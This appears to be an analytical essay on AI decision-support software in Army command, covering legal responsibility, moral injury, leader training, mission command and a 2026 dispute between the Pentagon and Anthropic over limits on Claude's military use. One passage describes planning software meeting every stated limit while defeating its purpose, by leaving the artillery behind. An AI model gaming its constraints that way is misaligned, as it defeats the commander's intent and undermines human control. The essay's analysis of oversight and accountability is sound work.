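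William Funches, who wrote chapter 11 of White's volume, wanted Army leaders to train AI systems themselves. He relied on a paper from the consultancy Accenture, which argued that managers who help train a system feel some ownership of it and trust its advice more. This is a doubtful way to build trust, because people can feel ownership of a bad program too. It is more useful for establishing responsibility, since a commander who has taught the program how to weigh delay against exposure cannot later say that an engineer made that choice. However, the next commander would inherit those preferences and might not notice them.

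### What the law still asks of commanders

The law of armed conflict applies to a decision whether or not software contributed to it. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions, including checking what a target is. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulas, all under the same body of law.

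Suppose the enemy guns stand beside a village. A program can estimate how many villagers a strike would kill and how much it would help the crossing. The commander has to judge whether those deaths would be excessive in relation to that benefit, and defend the judgement.

The law judges a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who relies on a well-tested tool within its limits has a better defence if the tool turns out to be wrong. But better software may also increase what the law expects of a careful commander. If a tool can search twenty years of records in seconds, it becomes harder to excuse a failure to find a note that a building is now a school.

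Commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This rule does not fit a program well, because a program cannot commit a crime or be punished. Prosecutors would have to look at the people who approved or used its output, but most war crimes require some form of intent or knowledge. An overworked reviewer who carelessly approves a bad target may therefore have committed no crime, although the state may still be responsible for the harm.

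In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt down individual tanks and break the law in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. There is a good case for holding the commander responsible, because tanks under threat can be expected to scatter. It would be safer still to order the drones before launch to return or ask for instructions if the formation breaks up.

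### Game-like decision support and moral injury

In chapter 12 of White's volume, James Boggess worries that decision support software could lead officers to make decisions that later cause them moral injury, a severe inner conflict that follows when people believe they have gravely violated their own moral standards. He compares the software, which shows enemies as icons and plans as graphics, to a video game, and cites research in which players applied different ethics inside a game than outside it. Officers who train on the software know that the exercises are unreal, and he fears that they would apply a game's ethics in battle. They might approve plans that they would normally reject and only later understand what they had done.

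The evidence from games is weak. The finding that players excuse killing because "it is only a game" comes from a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university. That excuse was true for the players, but an officer who knows the brigade is real cannot use it. Boggess needed evidence that officers lose sight of the difference, and the closest he came was a report that some people who work with unmanned aircraft compare coordinating airstrikes to playing a video game.

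Boggess relied more heavily on the example of rifle training. In the 1960s the US Army replaced fixed round targets with moving human silhouettes, so that soldiers would fire by reflex. Citing Dave Grossman's book *On Killing*, Boggess wrote that only 15 to 20 per cent of American soldiers fired at the enemy in the Second World War, compared with 90 to 95 per cent in Vietnam. The Second World War figure came from the Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, and other historians have long doubted that he counted systematically. Even if both figures are right, other differences between the two wars could explain some of the increase.

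Boggess's best evidence is an interview with Jason Moore, a soldier who fought in Mogadishu in 1993. Moore said the battle had felt like a moving target range, and that he was most upset by how easy it had been to keep pulling the trigger. This matches the sequence Boggess describes of action without reflection followed by distress. But Moore was firing a rifle at people he could see, with no software involved and almost no time to think, whereas a staff choosing a crossing has hours.

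Military staffs have planned battles with map symbols for generations, so the number of targets is a better reason for concern than the look of the screen. An officer who must clear a target every 48 seconds has little chance to think about the people in the building, whether the screen shows an icon or a photograph. Lushenko's survey also counts somewhat against Boggess, because officers who read short, abstract scenarios still lowered their trust most when civilian deaths were high, although answering a survey is very different from fighting.

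Boggess, citing a 1995 article on theology and trauma, added that soldiers with an inadequate moral or religious grounding are more vulnerable to moral injury. The opposite is at least as plausible on his own definition, because people with strong beliefs have more to violate. Boggess was usually careful to write that these effects "may" occur, but White was less careful when summarizing the volume, writing that the game-like effect "often leads to moral disengagement".

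As one remedy, Boggess discussed software that scores each plan against ethical principles. He cited a study that compared such a model with the answers of about 1,000 military members and humanities experts and found the model "rather accurate". As with CADET's plans, the study measured agreement with the people surveyed. Boggess also noted that somebody could change the weights to get the plan they wanted.

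His proposal for a moral review after every exercise is better and would require few resources. After a simulated crossing, the staff would discuss who would have died and whether the plan was acceptable. The Army could test his theory at the same time by giving some staffs only icons and others photographs and estimates of the number of civilians nearby, then comparing the plans they approved.

Boggess concluded that a trained soldier "must always remain in or on the loop" to catch morally questionable plans, which is hard to reconcile with White's doubts in the same volume. This requirement could also make moral injury worse. A reviewer with 14 seconds for each target has almost no control over the result, but is still the person who pressed the button and may feel guilty for years.

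### Van Den Bosch's training agenda

Eric Van Den Bosch wanted to prepare officers for this work by changing the Army Leadership Requirements Model, the Army's official list of what a leader should be and do. The model has three attributes (character, presence and intellect) and three competencies (leads, develops and achieves). He thought the headings could stay but their content would have to change. Sound judgement, part of intellect, would be harder when a machine's reasoning was not obvious, and developing a team would include developing its machines. Leaders would also have to accept that they were no longer the best or most expert at many tasks.

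One of the three skills he said leaders should learn was defining and communicating constraints for machines, including an ethical framework. Good constraints are hard to write. If a commander orders that no company may spend more than twenty minutes in range of enemy guns and that the last vehicle must cross by dawn, a program could satisfy both limits by leaving the artillery behind. Officers could practise by writing limits for an exercise while colleagues look for plans that obey every limit but defeat the purpose.

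Leaders would also learn to identify and correct divergent machine behaviour. Correcting a program is different from correcting a lieutenant, because a change that fixes one plan may alter the program's advice in other situations and invalidate earlier test results. A field commander should normally reject the plan, stop using the faulty function, report the fault, and leave any retraining of the program to people who can test the result.

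The most unusual part of the agenda was that leaders should be ready for a machine to identify their own behaviour as divergent, perhaps rightly. Suppose a commander who has been awake for thirty hours orders a crossing that breaks the twenty-minute limit he set that afternoon. The program is well placed to flag this because it is comparing the order with the commander's own rule. It is much less well placed to flag a change of aim, because the commander may have just spoken to division headquarters. A reasonable rule would let the program flag an order and ask the commander for a one-line reason, but not block the order.

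A written record of such objections could push commanders towards following the program. Suppose a commander who disagrees with the program believes there is a 60 per cent chance that his or her own choice is right. Failure would do ten units of damage to the commander's career after overruling the program, but only three after following it. The expected damage is 4 units for overruling (0.4 × 10) and 1.8 for following (0.6 × 3). The commander can therefore protect his or her career by taking advice that he or she thinks is probably wrong. Overruling the program would carry less career risk only if the commander were more than about 77 per cent sure. The Army could reduce this pressure by judging both kinds of failure in the same way, on the evidence the commander had at the time.

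### Mission command and machines that direct people

Van Den Bosch wanted mission command to underpin the new training, but mission command applies only partly to machines. A battalion commander who receives a superior's intent understands why it matters, accepts responsibility for how to fulfil it, and may lose the command after failing. A program can keep within limits but faces no consequences for failure, so a commander who delegates tasks to it keeps all of the responsibility.

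In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, a 2023 article in the Army War College's journal *Parameters*, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke warned that future teams are more likely to consist of AI directing people than people directing AI. The minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, reverses the centaur.

Sparrow and Henschke's argument relies on machines having advanced faster at mental tasks than at moving over rough ground and handling objects. Charles Cain cited the same pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, in chapter 3 of White's volume. He concluded that people and machines would complement each other, with people supplying objectives, creativity and ethics. But the paradox supports Sparrow and Henschke at least as well. If software plans better than people, and people handle rough ground better than robots, then on efficiency alone software should do the planning and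 people the physical work. The rapid improvement of language models since 2023 has made their warning more plausible.

An army could end up with this arrangement without officially adopting it. At the crossing, the program might assign every company a route, speed and departure time and revise them each minute. A company commander who asked why would get a fluent answer but have no time to dispute it. The brigade commander would still formally be in charge, but mission command would have largely disappeared below brigade level.

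Taking direction from a machine can make people safer. Airline pilots, for example, follow automatic instructions to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide. Those instructions serve an aim that everyone on board shares. But an instruction to lead a column forward under fire asks some soldiers to accept a higher risk of death for the sake of others, so they have a strong claim to receive it from a person who has weighed that risk and will answer for it.

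### Doctrine and education since 2017

In 2019 the Army replaced the leadership manual that Van Den Bosch cited, but the new one, ADP 6-22, kept the same three attributes and three competencies. In December 2025 the Army announced a career field for officers who specialise in AI. Specialists can help a brigade set up and check its software, but the commander still needs to know when to overrule it.

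The White House's June 2026 memorandum goes further, giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop and implement a curriculum on AI for national security. The curriculum is to teach personnel to use AI according to official guidance and to understand its capabilities and limitations. These aims overlap with the first two of Van Den Bosch's skills, but the memorandum does not mention teaching leaders to accept correction from a machine.

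Knowing AI's limitations may not be enough, since planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. The Army should judge the curriculum by how officers handle correct and incorrect AI advice afterwards, not by how many complete it.

### Disputes with suppliers over military use

A commander's authority over a program also depends on the company that supplies it. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 raised the question of whether companies should take part in such work at all. The main dispute of 2026 was over who sets the limits once a company takes part. Just Security reports that in February the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use the company's model, Claude, which was already running on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance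 of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should determine how American forces fight, and that a contractor should not have a veto. It said it did not intend to use the model for either restricted purpose. The June memorandum turned the concern about vetoes into general policy. No company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

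Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible. It accepted other military uses, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

The government has the stronger case on control during operations. If a supplier could switch off the crossing program while half the brigade was on the bridge, it would have power over soldiers' lives that no commander had given it. But a condition agreed before purchase is different. A company that knows how its model fails has good reason to state what the model is unfit for, as a bridge-builder states a load limit, and the government can buy elsewhere if it disagrees. Buying elsewhere became easier in May, when the Pentagon cleared more suppliers for its most classified networks.

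Leaving the limits to the law is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as long as the main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. If Congress passed something like the Senate committee's draft, a supplier would have less reason to write its own limits on weapons, and the Pentagon could argue more convincingly that elected representatives had set the limits.

Neither of Anthropic's restrictions covered the situation most relevant to command, in which software recommends and an officer approves. Claude was part of Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February, at the height of the dispute. Both sides accepted that a person should approve each strike, but neither restriction specified how much time that person should have to check it.
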